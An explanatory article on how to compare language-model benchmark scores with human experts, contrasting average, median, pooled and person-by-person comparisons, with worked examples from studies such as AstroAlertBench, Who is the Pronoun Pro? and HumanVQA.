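# Average scores and person-by-person counts in claims that a language model beats human experts

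## What "beats human experts" can mean

Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking them questions and counting the right answers. A score of 60% means little on its own, so researchers often give the same test to people who know the subject. If the model scores higher, the result is often reported under a headline such as "AI beats human experts". But people's scores also differ from one another, sometimes by more than the model's score differs from any of theirs. Whether the headline is true depends on which of these people, or which combination of them, the model has to beat.

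### What goes into the comparison

The human baseline is the set of human results that researchers compare with the model's. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend taking it from a large sample of people who do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Many tests have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks (standard tests for models) that combine images and text, and found a human baseline in 49.

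In these comparisons, "expert" covers anyone whose answers the model is measured against, so the label can overstate their skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares models with people at telling a singular "they" from a plural one. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, while those who made no such claim got 69.0% and a group of local students got 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would comfortably beat the self-described experts but lose to the students.

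A question-level score records how one answerer did on one question, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Forecasting tests often use the Brier score instead, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A person's percentage, a group's average and a panel's result all combine question-level scores, and a reader who sees only the total cannot combine them differently. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that ten hired forecasters did far better than OpenAI's o3 model, with a median score of 0.0225 against o3's 0.1352. But the forecasters' mean over the 157 questions was 0.1573, worse than o3's score, so the size of the gap means little until both sides use the same summary.

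All of these comparisons need an answer key, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct (called "gold labels" in papers on labelling). Some keys, such as an exam board's answers or the actual outcome of an experiment, exist independently of the people taking the test. Others are just the opinions of earlier people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people items from nine benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgment, and their answers matched the published keys only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether a remark was supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that had learned the conventions of that key would "beat" most people without being any better at judging whether a remark is supportive.

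Some answer keys contain clear errors. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found a question in *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tests, for which the key marks "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false. In a letter to readers, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng advised checking the labels before trying to beat the human score if people wrote the key and other people score well below 100% against it.

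### Four claims under one headline

Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* gives hypothetical error rates for reading x-rays: 15% for a person with a little training, 10% for a junior doctor, 5% for an experienced doctor, and 2% for a small team of doctors who debate each image. Any of these could be called "human-level". A system with a 4% error rate would beat every individual in the example but make twice as many mistakes as the team.

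A claim that a language model beats real experts can mean four things. The model may score above the experts' average score, above most of the experts individually, above the best expert, or above a panel that combines their answers.

One small data set shows the difference between all four meanings. In *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), five astronomers sorted the same 15 telescope alerts into five categories, such as supernova, asteroid and false alarm. They got 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2 right, an average of 4.6. The panel got credit for an alert only when at least three astronomers were right, which happened 4 times. Chen and colleagues then scored the models on the same alerts.

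| Model | Correct out of 15 | Above the average (4.6)? | Astronomers outscored | Above the best (7)? | Above the panel (4)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, with thinking | 8 | yes | 5 of 5 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.4, high thinking | 6 | yes | 3 of 5, level with one | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 5 | yes | 2 of 5, level with one | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no thinking | 4 | no | 2 of 5 | no | level |

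Gemini 2.5 Flash scores above the average astronomer but outscores only two of the five. GPT-5.4 outscores the panel but scores below one of its members. Fifteen alerts are far too few to rank anybody. The astronomers could also answer "don't know", which counted as wrong, while the models had to choose. This handicap was small, since the astronomers gave that answer only 8 times in 75, and random guesses on those 8 would have added between one and two right answers to their combined 23.

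### Which decision each claim serves

Suppose a laboratory gives each case to whichever expert is free. Using a model instead means replacing a randomly chosen expert, whose expected score is the average of the individual scores. If only the number of right answers matters, the model just has to beat that average, even if it does so only because a few weak experts lower it. The average is also the default summary of human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires a justification when a human summary is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's.

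Someone who already has a particular expert wants to know whether the model is likely to do better than that person, and the share of experts the model beats helps answer this. Burnell and colleagues recommend placing a system along the human distribution by the percentage of people it outperforms. An earlier framework, summarised in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), names levels of performance by this percentage: "competent" above 50%, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99%, and "superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. On the detective-style cases of *Watson & Holmes* (2026), GPT-4.1 performed at the level of the average participant and GPT-5 at the level of the top 5%, but both results could be described as "human-level". In *Edustories* (2026), the best model predicted how classroom interventions turned out with an accuracy of 0.580. The weaker human experts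 scored between 0.573 and 0.587 and the strongest 0.642, so the claim that the model "reaches expert accuracy" is true for some experts and false for others.

Beating the best expert matters to anyone who can call on that person, or who wants to know whether a machine can do what no available human can. Deep Blue's chess match against Garry Kasparov set this standard, and Declerck and colleagues complain that language researchers settled for a vaguer one. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. For example, if five equally skilled experts each have a 30% chance of getting any question right on a 15-question test, the top scorer will average about 6.6 right, or 44%, through luck alone. The best astronomer's 7 out of 15 is therefore weak evidence that this astronomer is better than the others. The best score among five people is also a poor guide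 to how well the best in the profession would do.

Many organisations never rely on a single expert. Breast screening in Southern Denmark uses two readers, with arbitration when they disagree. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared a specialised AI system (not a language model) with the first readers on 249,402 screenings and found that, at one of two settings, it was comparable to them on every measure of accuracy. This result supports replacing the first reader with the AI, but not replacing both readers and the arbitrator, because a panel usually does better than its individual members. If five experts each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time, so a model that gets 75% right would beat each expert but not the panel.

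Voting can also lower accuracy. If the same five experts were each right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time. The astronomers' panel also scored nothing on 7 of the 15 alerts because no category got three votes, whereas a real committee would have discussed those alerts to reach a decision.

In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) measured the "number needed to beat", which is how many people's ratings a researcher must average before the result is as good as the model's. For GPT-4, on four sets of judgments about English words, the number was always above one and sometimes as low as two. GPT-4 was therefore better than a typical single rater but, on some tasks, no better than the average of two people's ratings.

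Published human baselines sometimes mix individual and panel scores. Most human scores in *SuperGLUE* are based on majority votes, often of five workers, but Declerck and colleagues point out that the score for one task, on the meanings of words, is the average of individual results. The leaderboard lists both kinds of score in a single "human" row, as if they came from one competitor.

### The statistics, in plain words

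Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and an expert gets 60 of the same 100. To judge whether the model's lead would hold up on another 100 similar questions, an analyst can use a paired comparison. The analyst sets aside every question that both got right or both got wrong, since those don't show a difference between the two. If both were right on 50 and both wrong on 20, that leaves 20 questions that only the model got right and 10 that only the expert did.

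The null hypothesis is that the model has no real advantage. If it were true, each of those 30 questions would be like a fair coin toss between the expert and the model, and the model would win 20 or more about 4.9% of the time. That figure is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to the model as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is one-sided because only results in the model's favour count. By convention, a result with a p-value below 5% is called "statistically significant", and the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

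Pairing matters because the strength of the evidence can differ greatly even when the two totals are the same. If both are right on 58 questions and both are wrong on 28, the scores are still 70 and 60, but only the model is right on 12 of the 14 remaining questions, and the p-value drops to 0.6%. An analyst who had only the totals and treated them as unrelated samples would get a p-value of about 7% in either case and declare no winner.

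A p-value is not the probability that the model is no better than the expert. A high p-value also does not show that the two are equal, since there may have been too few questions to detect a difference. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking outscored the best astronomer 8 to 7, and the coin-toss p-value for a one-question lead is exactly 50%, no matter how many alerts both got right. Against the weakest astronomer, who got 2 right, the p-value is between 1.6% and 5.5%, depending on that overlap. By the same test, the model could be statistically ahead of at most two astronomers, even though it outscored all five.

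Even those two would be suspect, because running many tests produces false wins. Suppose a model is exactly as good as each of 20 experts. At the 5% threshold, about one test in 20 will show a win by luck, so the analyst should expect to count one expert as beaten. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false win would be 64%. They are not quite independent, because the model's answers are the same in every test, so a lucky run of questions raises its score against every expert. Anyone who counts experts beaten therefore needs stronger evidence from each test. One way to require it is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared wins that are not real.

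### Where the person-by-person count comes from

The proposal to test a model against each human separately came from research on data annotation. Researchers in many fields now use language models to label texts and images, which human annotators used to do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for when that replacement is justified. It assumes that no answer key exists, because experts are too expensive to produce one, and uses the group of annotators as the standard instead. Its alt-test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that person each agree with the rest. The model gets a margin in its favour because it is cheaper than a human, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

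In that setting the group's opinion is the standard, so a model cannot show that it knows better than the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels drawn from a fixed set of categories, a model that always gives the majority answer is optimal. With an answer key, a model can be shown to do better than the group. In a short appendix, C.5, they adapt the test to measure whether a model outperforms humans. The key replaces the other annotators' answers, the margin drops to zero, and the result is the share of humans whom the model statistically outperforms. They name two published claims that rest on averages, one about a neurology examination and one about predicting the results of neuroscience experiments, but they rerun neither. The main paper's experiments, on ten datasets, all concern labelling, and the only worked example of the count for claims about beating experts uses three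 invented exam scores.

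## How an average human score misleads

In an invented example, three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam, and the model scores 70. The model beats the human average of 60 by ten points, even though two of the three people outscored it. Calderon and colleagues instead give the model a winning rate of 0.33, because it beats one person in three, assuming that its lead over that person is statistically significant.

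### One weak expert

The model's leads over the three people are −10, −10 and +50 points. They average +10 because one large lead outweighs two small deficits. The model can beat the human average without the weakest person scoring as low as 20. If that person scores x, the human average is (160 + x)/3, which is below the model's 70 for any x below 50.

Recruiting more experts makes the average less misleading only if a smaller share of them are weak. If a model scores 70, one expert in ten scores 20 and the rest score 80, the experts' average is 74 and the model falls below it. If one expert in five scores 20, the average is 68 whether there are ten experts or ten thousand, and the model beats it while losing to 80% of them. The model beats the average whenever more than one expert in six scores 20. Beating the average guarantees only that at least one expert scored lower than the model.

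Statisticians meet the same problem when they evaluate medical treatments and public programmes. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (2024) notes that a treatment with a positive average effect may harm most of the population if a tiny proportion benefit enormously. Replacing an expert with the model is similar, because it lowers the score by ten points for two of the experts and raises it by fifty for the other.

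A researcher could instead remove weak experts before averaging. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score of 20% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests the person misread the instructions or didn't try. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* removed participants who scored below chance on questions that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The 20 people who remained averaged 78.5%. Eighteen of them were crowdworkers, and crowdworkers as a whole had averaged about 69%, so the filter raised the score a model had to beat by nearly ten points. Some of that rise is probably luck, because choosing people for their accuracy also favours those whose guesses happened to be right.

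In that study, the filter did not change the conclusion. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, and only one of the 73 people scored higher, with 95.7%. For a model that scored in the mid-70s, the conclusion would have depended on the filter.

### One expert who supplied most of the answers

Calderon and colleagues add that a human mean may mostly reflect the people who contributed the most answers, but they give no worked example. In a hypothetical case, expert A answers 400 questions and gets 50% right, while experts B and C each answer 50 and get 80% right.

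The human average can now be calculated in two ways. The pooled average is the number of correct human answers divided by the total number of human answers, here (200 + 40 + 40)/500, or 56%. The per-person average is the mean of the three experts' scores, (50 + 80 + 80)/3, or 70%. A model that gets 65% right on each expert's questions scores nine points above the pooled average but five points below the per-person average, and it outscores only one of the three experts.

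A supplied 400 of the 500 answers and so counts eight times as much as B in the pooled average. The pooled average minus the average of the three people's scores equals the covariance between the number of questions each person answered and their score, divided by the average number of questions per person. The covariance is the average of the products of each person's two deviations from the mean. A answered 233 questions more than the mean of 167 and scored 20 points below the mean of 70, which gives a product of about −4,667. B and C each answered 117 fewer and scored 10 points higher, which gives about −1,167 each. The three products average −2,333, and dividing by 167 gives −14, which is 56 minus 70.

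The two averages therefore agree if everyone answers the same number of questions, or if how much people answer is unrelated to how well they do. In *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark on understanding small steps in an activity, three raters each judged all 320 samples. Dividing the sum of their 960 marks by 960 gives the same human score as averaging the three raters' scores. The raters have equal numbers of marks partly because a rater who calls an item unanswerable gets zero for it. If *EgoIntent* had left such items out of that rater's score instead, cautious raters would have contributed fewer marks, and the two averages could have differed.

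In many studies, how much work a person does could easily be related to how well they do it. People paid by the item may rush, finishing more items and getting more wrong. Volunteers who find the questions easy may stay longest.

A close parallel arises in medical trials that assign whole hospitals or schools, called clusters, to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) imagine three clusters of 10 participants, in which the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, in which it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 if every participant counts equally and 3 if every cluster does. Both figures are correct, but the first is the effect on the average participant and the second is the effect in the average cluster, so Kahan and colleagues urge researchers to decide in advance which they want to know. They also warn that some common regression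 methods use other weights and can end up estimating neither effect.

The choice of weighting can change a study's conclusion. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* reports odds ratios from a real trial, where a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The ratio was 1.65 (p = 0.04) when participants were weighted equally and 1.38 (p = 0.17) when clusters were. Only the first result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

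Researchers can also weight people unequally when they combine groups of experts. Everyone in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* labelled 48 examples, but the groups differed in size: 41 self-described experts, 25 other crowdworkers and only 7 local students. The students did best. Averaging over people gives about 69.9%, while averaging the three groups' scores gives 72.8%. A model that scored 71% would beat the first average but not the second.

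#### Rerunning the analysis without the dominant expert

One expert supplied an unusually large share of the human responses in a study of citation habits, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study gave eleven language models random selections of 30 papers and asked them to cite at most ten from each. The models kept favouring the same papers. To see whether any competent reader would do the same, the study had eight researchers familiar with the field complete 53 of the models' 120 prompts, and one of them completed 41 of those 53.

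The task had no answer key, so the measure was concentration, the share of all citations that went to the most-cited tenth of the papers. On the 53 prompts, the models' shares ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The pooled experts' share was 18.9%, close to the 18.7% that random picks would produce.

The eight experts contributed so unequally that the comparison is effectively with fewer than two. The squares of their shares of the work add up to at least 0.606. One divided by 0.606 is about 1.65, the number of people who would give the same sum if they had shared the work equally. For A, B and C the equivalent number is 1.5.

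Alemohammad and colleagues ran the same statistics on all eight experts, on the dominant one alone, and on the other seven.

| Experts included | Share of citations to the top tenth | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| The dominant expert alone | 19.6% | 19.9% |
| The other seven | 31.4% | 29.8% |

The other seven completed only 12 prompts between them, and with so few picks spread over 120 papers, some papers will look like favourites by chance. Their picks looked as concentrated as the models', but random picks on the same prompts were nearly as concentrated. A separate test for favouritism towards particular papers found no clear sign of shared preferences in any of the three groups (p-values between 0.22 and 0.31).

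This is decent evidence that the dominant expert's habits did not create the result. It is weaker evidence about the other seven, because 12 prompts could easily miss a moderate shared preference. Pooling can also hide individual tastes, since the combined picks of seven people with strong but different favourites could still look random. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that the experts' preferences could be at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's without being detected, but they note that this limit applies to the pooled group, not to each person.

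The same check on A, B and C gives 56% for all three, 50% for A alone and 80% for B and C together. A model that scores 65% is above the first two figures and well below the third. The citation study's conclusion held without its dominant expert, but a claim that this model "beats the experts" would not hold without A.

### One exceptional expert

The average can also make a model that outscores most experts look worse than most of them. If five experts score 65, 65, 65, 65 and 100, their average is 72. A model that scores 70 is two points below that average, even though it outscores four of the five experts. With four experts at 65, any fifth score above 90 raises the average above the model's 70.

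Whether a model beats the human average can depend on which people are included in that average. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on a task that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. A program scores each list by how far apart the words are. Several leading models scored above the average for all the people, but every model on the main list scored below the average for the top half.

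The highest scorers pull up the average of the top half, just as the expert at 100 pulls up the average of the five. If scores follow a bell curve, that average sits at about the 79th percentile of everyone. A model could outscore three-quarters of all people and still fall short of it, so falling short doesn't show that everyone in the more creative half of humanity beats AI.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested GPT-4 at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At the highest temperature, its mean score was 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. These were all of the scores in the bottom half and 44% of those in the top half. The top half's average alone does not show that so many of its members scored below the model.

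### Replacing the average with the median

The obvious fix is to use the median, the middle score when the experts' scores are ranked. An extreme score can't change it much, because lowering the lowest score or raising the highest doesn't change the middle one. The table compares the median with the other measures, assuming that the experts in the first and third rows all answered the same number of questions.

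| Experts' scores | Model | Pooled average | Per-person average | Median | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 20 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 1 of 3 |
| 50 (on 400 questions), 80, 80 (on 50 each) | 65 | 56 | 70 | 80 | 1 of 3 |
| 65, 65, 65, 65, 100 | 70 | 72 | 72 | 65 | 4 of 5 |

In every row, comparing the model with the median correctly shows whether it beat most of the experts. The model scores below the median in the two rows where most experts did better, and above it in the row where most did worse. By definition, a model that scores above the median has outscored at least half of the experts.

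The median has to be calculated from people's scores, not their individual answers. In the second row, 280 of the 500 pooled answers are right, so the median answer is "right", which doesn't help in judging a model that scores 65%.

The median can also jump when there are few experts. If one of the experts who scored 80 in the first row had scored 20 instead, the average would have dropped from 60 to 40, but the median would have dropped from 80 to 20. The median of three scores is one person's score, so one expert's bad day can change whether the model appears to beat the experts.

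Beating the median shows only that the model outscored at least half of the experts, not how many more it outscored or by how much. If five experts score 69, 69, 69, 100 and 100, their median is 69. A model that scores 70 beats that median because it leads three experts by one point each, even though it trails the other two by 30 points each. It still falls below the experts' average of 81.4, which, unlike the median, reflects the size of those deficits.

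### What the average gets right

The average is still useful when a case could go to any of the experts. If a laboratory assigned each of 300 cases at random to one of the three experts scoring 80, 80 and 20, they would get about 180 right, as their average of 60 predicts. The model, which scores 70, would get about 210 right, so switching to it would improve the laboratory's expected results even though it does worse than two of the three experts. The median expert score of 80 would wrongly predict 240 right answers from the experts.

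Health economists defend the average for the same reason. Medical costs are often very skewed, with a few patients costing far more than the rest, and statisticians often use the median or ranks for such data. But *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* describes it as widely accepted that policy makers need the population mean, because they can multiply the mean, but not the median, by the number of patients to get the total bill.

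The argument about costs also applies to choosing between treatments. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) gives an example in which one treatment works best for most individuals, but giving everybody a different one leads to the fewest events (the outcomes that the treatments are meant to prevent). A hospital might choose the first treatment if it wanted to help the largest number of individuals, but would choose the second if it wanted the fewest events.

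An average also keeps the size of each difference, which a count discards. If three experts score 80, 80 and 20, a model that scores 21 and a model that scores 79 each beat one expert, even though the models are 58 points apart. Calderon and colleagues recognise this weakness in their own winning rate, which can take only four values when there are three people. A model that does at least as well as a given person on 60% of the questions gets the same credit as one that does so on 90%, provided both results are significant. To compare models, they therefore recommend averaging this percentage, called the advantage probability, over the people.

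When answers are graded, the average has another strength, which is that it doesn't depend on how an analyst pairs the marks. Suppose an expert gets 2, 5 and 8 out of ten on three questions, and the model gets 3, 6 and 1. Question by question, the model wins two out of three. But if an analyst compares each of the model's marks with each of the expert's, the model wins only three of the nine pairs. The averages are 3.3 for the model and 5 for the expert either way. This is a version of Hand's paradox. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) discusses the paradox in medical trials, where comparing each person's own outcomes and comparing whole groups can give opposite results. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two ways of counting wins and losses always favour the same side.

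The case for the average assumes, among other things, that the laboratory can't choose among its experts. If it knows who is weak, it can keep the two at 80 and give only the third expert's cases to the model, for an expected score of 76.7, compared with 60 now and 70 if the model handled every case. The laboratory can find this option only by looking at the experts' individual scores. The same applies to the experts at 65, 65, 65, 65 and 100. Replacing all five with a model at 70 would lower the expected score from 72 to 70, as the average implies, but replacing only the four weaker experts would raise it to 76.

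Another assumption is that the test resembles the work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* used roughly equal numbers of three kinds of "they", but the easier plural is by far the most common in ordinary text. Reweighting the results to match ordinary text raised the projected accuracy of the 20 selected people from 78.5% to 92.3%, and that of the best model from 94.5% to 98.6%. The model's lead shrank from 16 points to about 6. An expected score used to forecast future work can be wrong if the work has a different mix of questions, or if too few experts were tested to represent their profession.

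### Which question each number answers

All four numbers can be useful to the same employer. In the table below, an employer of A, B and C is considering the model that scores 65%.

| The employer's question | Number to use | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would accuracy rise if the model took over all the work, with A now doing 80% of it? | Pooled average, 56% | Yes, by 9 points |
| Would accuracy rise if A, B and C now shared the work equally? | Per-person average, 70% | No, it would fall by 5 points |
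| Does the model outscore at least half of the experts? | Median, 80% | No |
| How many of the experts does it outscore? | Person-by-person count | One of three |

The pooled average suits the employer only if A does most of the work. In a published study, the number of answers each expert gave may depend mostly on who had time to take part, so the pooled average may not describe any workplace. A headline that a model "beats experts" is also a claim about people, so the per-person average is the better default of the two. But it supports only the claim that the model scores higher than a randomly chosen expert would on average. Saying that the model is better than most experts requires the median expert score or a count of the experts it outscores.

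*The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, a literature review, recommends publishing both the mean and the median, because a family wants to know the typical cost and a health service has to budget for the total. Studies of models and experts can go further with almost no extra work by listing each expert's score and number of answers, which is enough to work out all four numbers in the table.

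## Collecting results that allow a fair comparison

A fair comparison starts from a record with one row for every answer an expert gave. Each row identifies the expert and the question, and gives both the expert's score and the model's score on that question. Each expert's overall score and number of answers are enough to work out an average or a median, but they don't show which questions the expert answered, and two experts can both score 70% on question sets of very different difficulty. The rows can't be recovered from summaries like these, but anyone who has the rows can calculate all the usual summaries, including a head-to-head comparison, which compares the model with one expert on exactly the questions that expert answered.

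### Matching the questions

In an invented example, a test has 200 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The model gets 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, for a total of 220 out of 300, or 73.3%. A generalist answers only the easy questions and a specialist answers only the hard ones.

| Comparison | Model | Human | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, against the generalist | 90% | 95% | −5 points |
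| Hard questions, against the specialist | 40% | 50% | −10 points |
| Whole test, against the per-person average | 73.3% | 72.5% | +0.8 points |
| Whole test, against the pooled average | 73.3% | 80% | −6.7 points |

The model beats the per-person average even though it trails each expert on the questions that expert answered. Hard questions count for a third of the model's score but half of the per-person average, which lowers the human figure. The pooled average correctly puts the experts ahead because exactly one expert answered each question, so the human answers contain the same mix of easy and hard questions as the model's.

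The pooled average can also mislead if hard questions make up a larger share of the human answers than of the model's. If five specialists had each answered all 100 hard questions and got 50% right, hard questions would account for 500 of the 700 human answers. The pooled average would be 440 out of 700, or 62.9%. The model's 73.3% would be about ten points higher, even though the model did worse than each of the six experts on the questions that expert answered.

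Scoring the model on each expert's questions before averaging fixes this problem. Against the original two experts, the model then averages 65% to their 72.5%. With five specialists, it gets 380 of the 700 matched answers right, or 54.3%, against the experts' 62.9%. After matching, the gap between the two averages is a weighted average of the model's leads over the individual experts, so the model cannot come out ahead of the group if it trails every expert in it. An expert who is very weak or who answered very many questions can still influence the result.

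Scoring models and experts on different items can change which appears to be ahead. *AstroAlertBench* lists the astronomers' average, 30.7%, in the same table as the models' scores, but the astronomers classified 15 alerts and the models 1,500. Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking scored 48.9% on the 1,500, 18 points above the astronomers' average. On the 15 alerts that the astronomers also classified, it scored 26.7%, four points below them. Chen and colleagues give the models' scores on those 15 alerts in an appendix.

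Sometimes it makes little difference that people were scored on fewer questions than the models. In *EgoIntent*, people judged 320 of the benchmark's 3,014 steps and scored 70.7. The strongest commercial model scored 53.8 on those 320 steps, while the best score on the full benchmark was 55.1. Researchers can tell whether the mismatch matters only by rescoring the models on the smaller set, which takes little work because the models have already answered those questions.

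Filtering questions can also make a comparison unfair. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people should find easy but that at least one model had got wrong in early trials. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The team then dropped every question that fewer than three people had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. On the remaining 136 questions, 90.8% of the human answers were right.

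Part of that rise comes from the filter itself. If each person had exactly an 80% chance on every question, keeping only the questions that at least three of the four solved would raise their apparent score to 87.5%, even though no question was easier than any other. To get an unbiased score, researchers would have to give the remaining questions to new people. Choosing questions that certain models got wrong lowers those models' scores, and probably the scores of similar models.

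The final figures for people and models also share a denominator of 544, which is misleading because the match is a coincidence. The people's 90.8% is 494 out of 544 answers, and the finished benchmark has 544 questions. But four people answered 136 questions each, whereas the models also answered three variants of every question. Kelly and colleagues warn against comparing people's accuracy on the candidate questions with the models' accuracy on the final ones.

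### Matching the format, time and tools

The same questions can be harder or easier depending on the answer format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version that asked for the single correct option. On the recommended version, which asks for all the correct options and has slightly different questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. When Reed and colleagues add human scores to a chart of Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they note that the experts took the harder version and the model was tested on the easier one, so the format accounts for part of any difference between their scores.

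Developers also leave questions out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the language model Beam, excludes 172 of the virology test's 279 questions because they need images. An expert score on the full test can't be fairly compared with a model score on the remaining 107, but anyone with the experts' question-by-question results could recalculate the expert score for those 107.

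On questions about pictures, viewing conditions can determine whether a model outscores people. *HumanVQA* gave people 960 such questions under four conditions and tested 20 models on them. Thirteen models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked. *HumanVQA* recommends the latter condition as the standard because it is closest to how models receive the questions.

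Even that condition can put people at a disadvantage. One benchmark tests small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in *HumanVQA* reached 60.6% at best, possibly because the details were too small to see on a fixed-size display. *HumanVQA* therefore advises researchers to let people zoom in, or to state that the display limited the human score.

Equal time is harder to define, because a model may take seconds to finish a task that takes a person an afternoon. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) marked a model's programs with the official scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. Contestants had five hours for three problems, while the model gave one response per run. The scores are on the same scale, but the tasks differed because the contestants had time to find and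 fix their mistakes.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at designing AI experiments, went further towards equal conditions. Its experts had fixed limits on time and computing power and used an assigned coding assistant, Claude Opus 4.8. They were paid to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The baseline is the best human attempt at each task, which is a higher standard than the average.

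Which tools a test should allow depends on the claim. Burnell and colleagues want people and models to have the same tools. They also argue for testing an AI system together with any tools built into it, and note that tests of people usually restrict outside help. Kelly and colleagues allowed people only a pen and paper or a blank notepad, and gave the models no web search or ability to run code. That design suits a claim about unaided ability. An employer choosing between a model and a professional would learn more from a test in which both used their normal tools.

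### Skipped questions and repeated runs

An expert who faces 100 four-option questions might answer 60, get 48 of them right and leave the rest blank. The expert's score is 48% if blanks count as wrong, 80% if the analyst ignores them, and 58% if each blank earns a quarter of a mark, the average for a random guess. A model that gets 65% of all 100 questions right scores higher than the expert under the first and third methods but lower under the second. An analyst who ignores the blanks must also remove those questions from the model's score. Since people tend to skip questions they find difficult, the model may well do better on the remaining 60 than it did on the full test.

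The fairest rule depends on why the expert skipped the question. A zero is reasonable if the question has an answer that the expert should know, but not if the question is defective. *EgoIntent* set a rule before collecting any human answers that items a rater called unanswerable would score zero. The rule mattered most when raters had to predict a person's next action from a video, a task they considered answerable only 70.8% of the time. *EgoIntent* also defines a check that rescores people and models on the items that at least two of the three raters considered answerable, which helps separate human failures from bad questions.

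Models skip questions too, when they refuse to answer or reach their output limit. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because their questions are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of its attempts, but counting these as failures lowered its result on the paper's strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. That measure requires a model to answer four related questions correctly four times each, so a single refusal fails the whole set.

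*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, instead corrects its scores for refusals and marks a result as unreliable if the model refused at least half the time. Corrected scores give a better idea of what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, while scores that count refusals as failures show how useful it is as supplied.

A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. *ABC-Bench* ran each model ten times on every task, and Kelly and colleagues ran theirs six times on every question. A single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was right 74.8% of the time on *Humanity's First Exam*. The chance that at least one of four attempts would be right was 85.4%, and the chance that all four would be right was 60.9%. An expert who answered each question once should be compared with the single-attempt score, because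 the second figure allows the model three extra attempts and the third requires it to be right four times on a question the expert had to get right only once.

It is best to record the result of every run, so that others can check whether a win depends on a lucky one. But repeating runs doesn't remove the need for more questions. Six runs on 100 questions show how consistent the model is on those 100, but not how it would do on others.

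### Choosing the experts

No statistical test can correct for recruiting the wrong people. If a model scores 70% and ten experts each score 75%, the model beats none of them. If the researchers add ten people who each score 40%, the group's average and median both drop to 57.5%, and the model outscores half of the group. The person-by-person count also reaches one half if the test has enough questions to make those ten leads statistically significant. A count limits how much one very weak expert can change the result, but it doesn't correct for a group with many weak members.

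Calderon and colleagues discuss this as a possible misuse of their test. In the test's usual form, the annotators' own labels are the standard, and careless annotators tend to make the model fail the test because their disagreements add noise. That protection disappears when a single trusted expert sets the standard and the model competes against weaker people to match it. The version for claims about outperforming humans has the same weakness, because an answer key takes the place of the trusted expert. Calderon and colleagues advise recruiting experts wherever possible, or at least highly trained crowdworkers. They also ask researchers to describe these people in detail and publish their answers.

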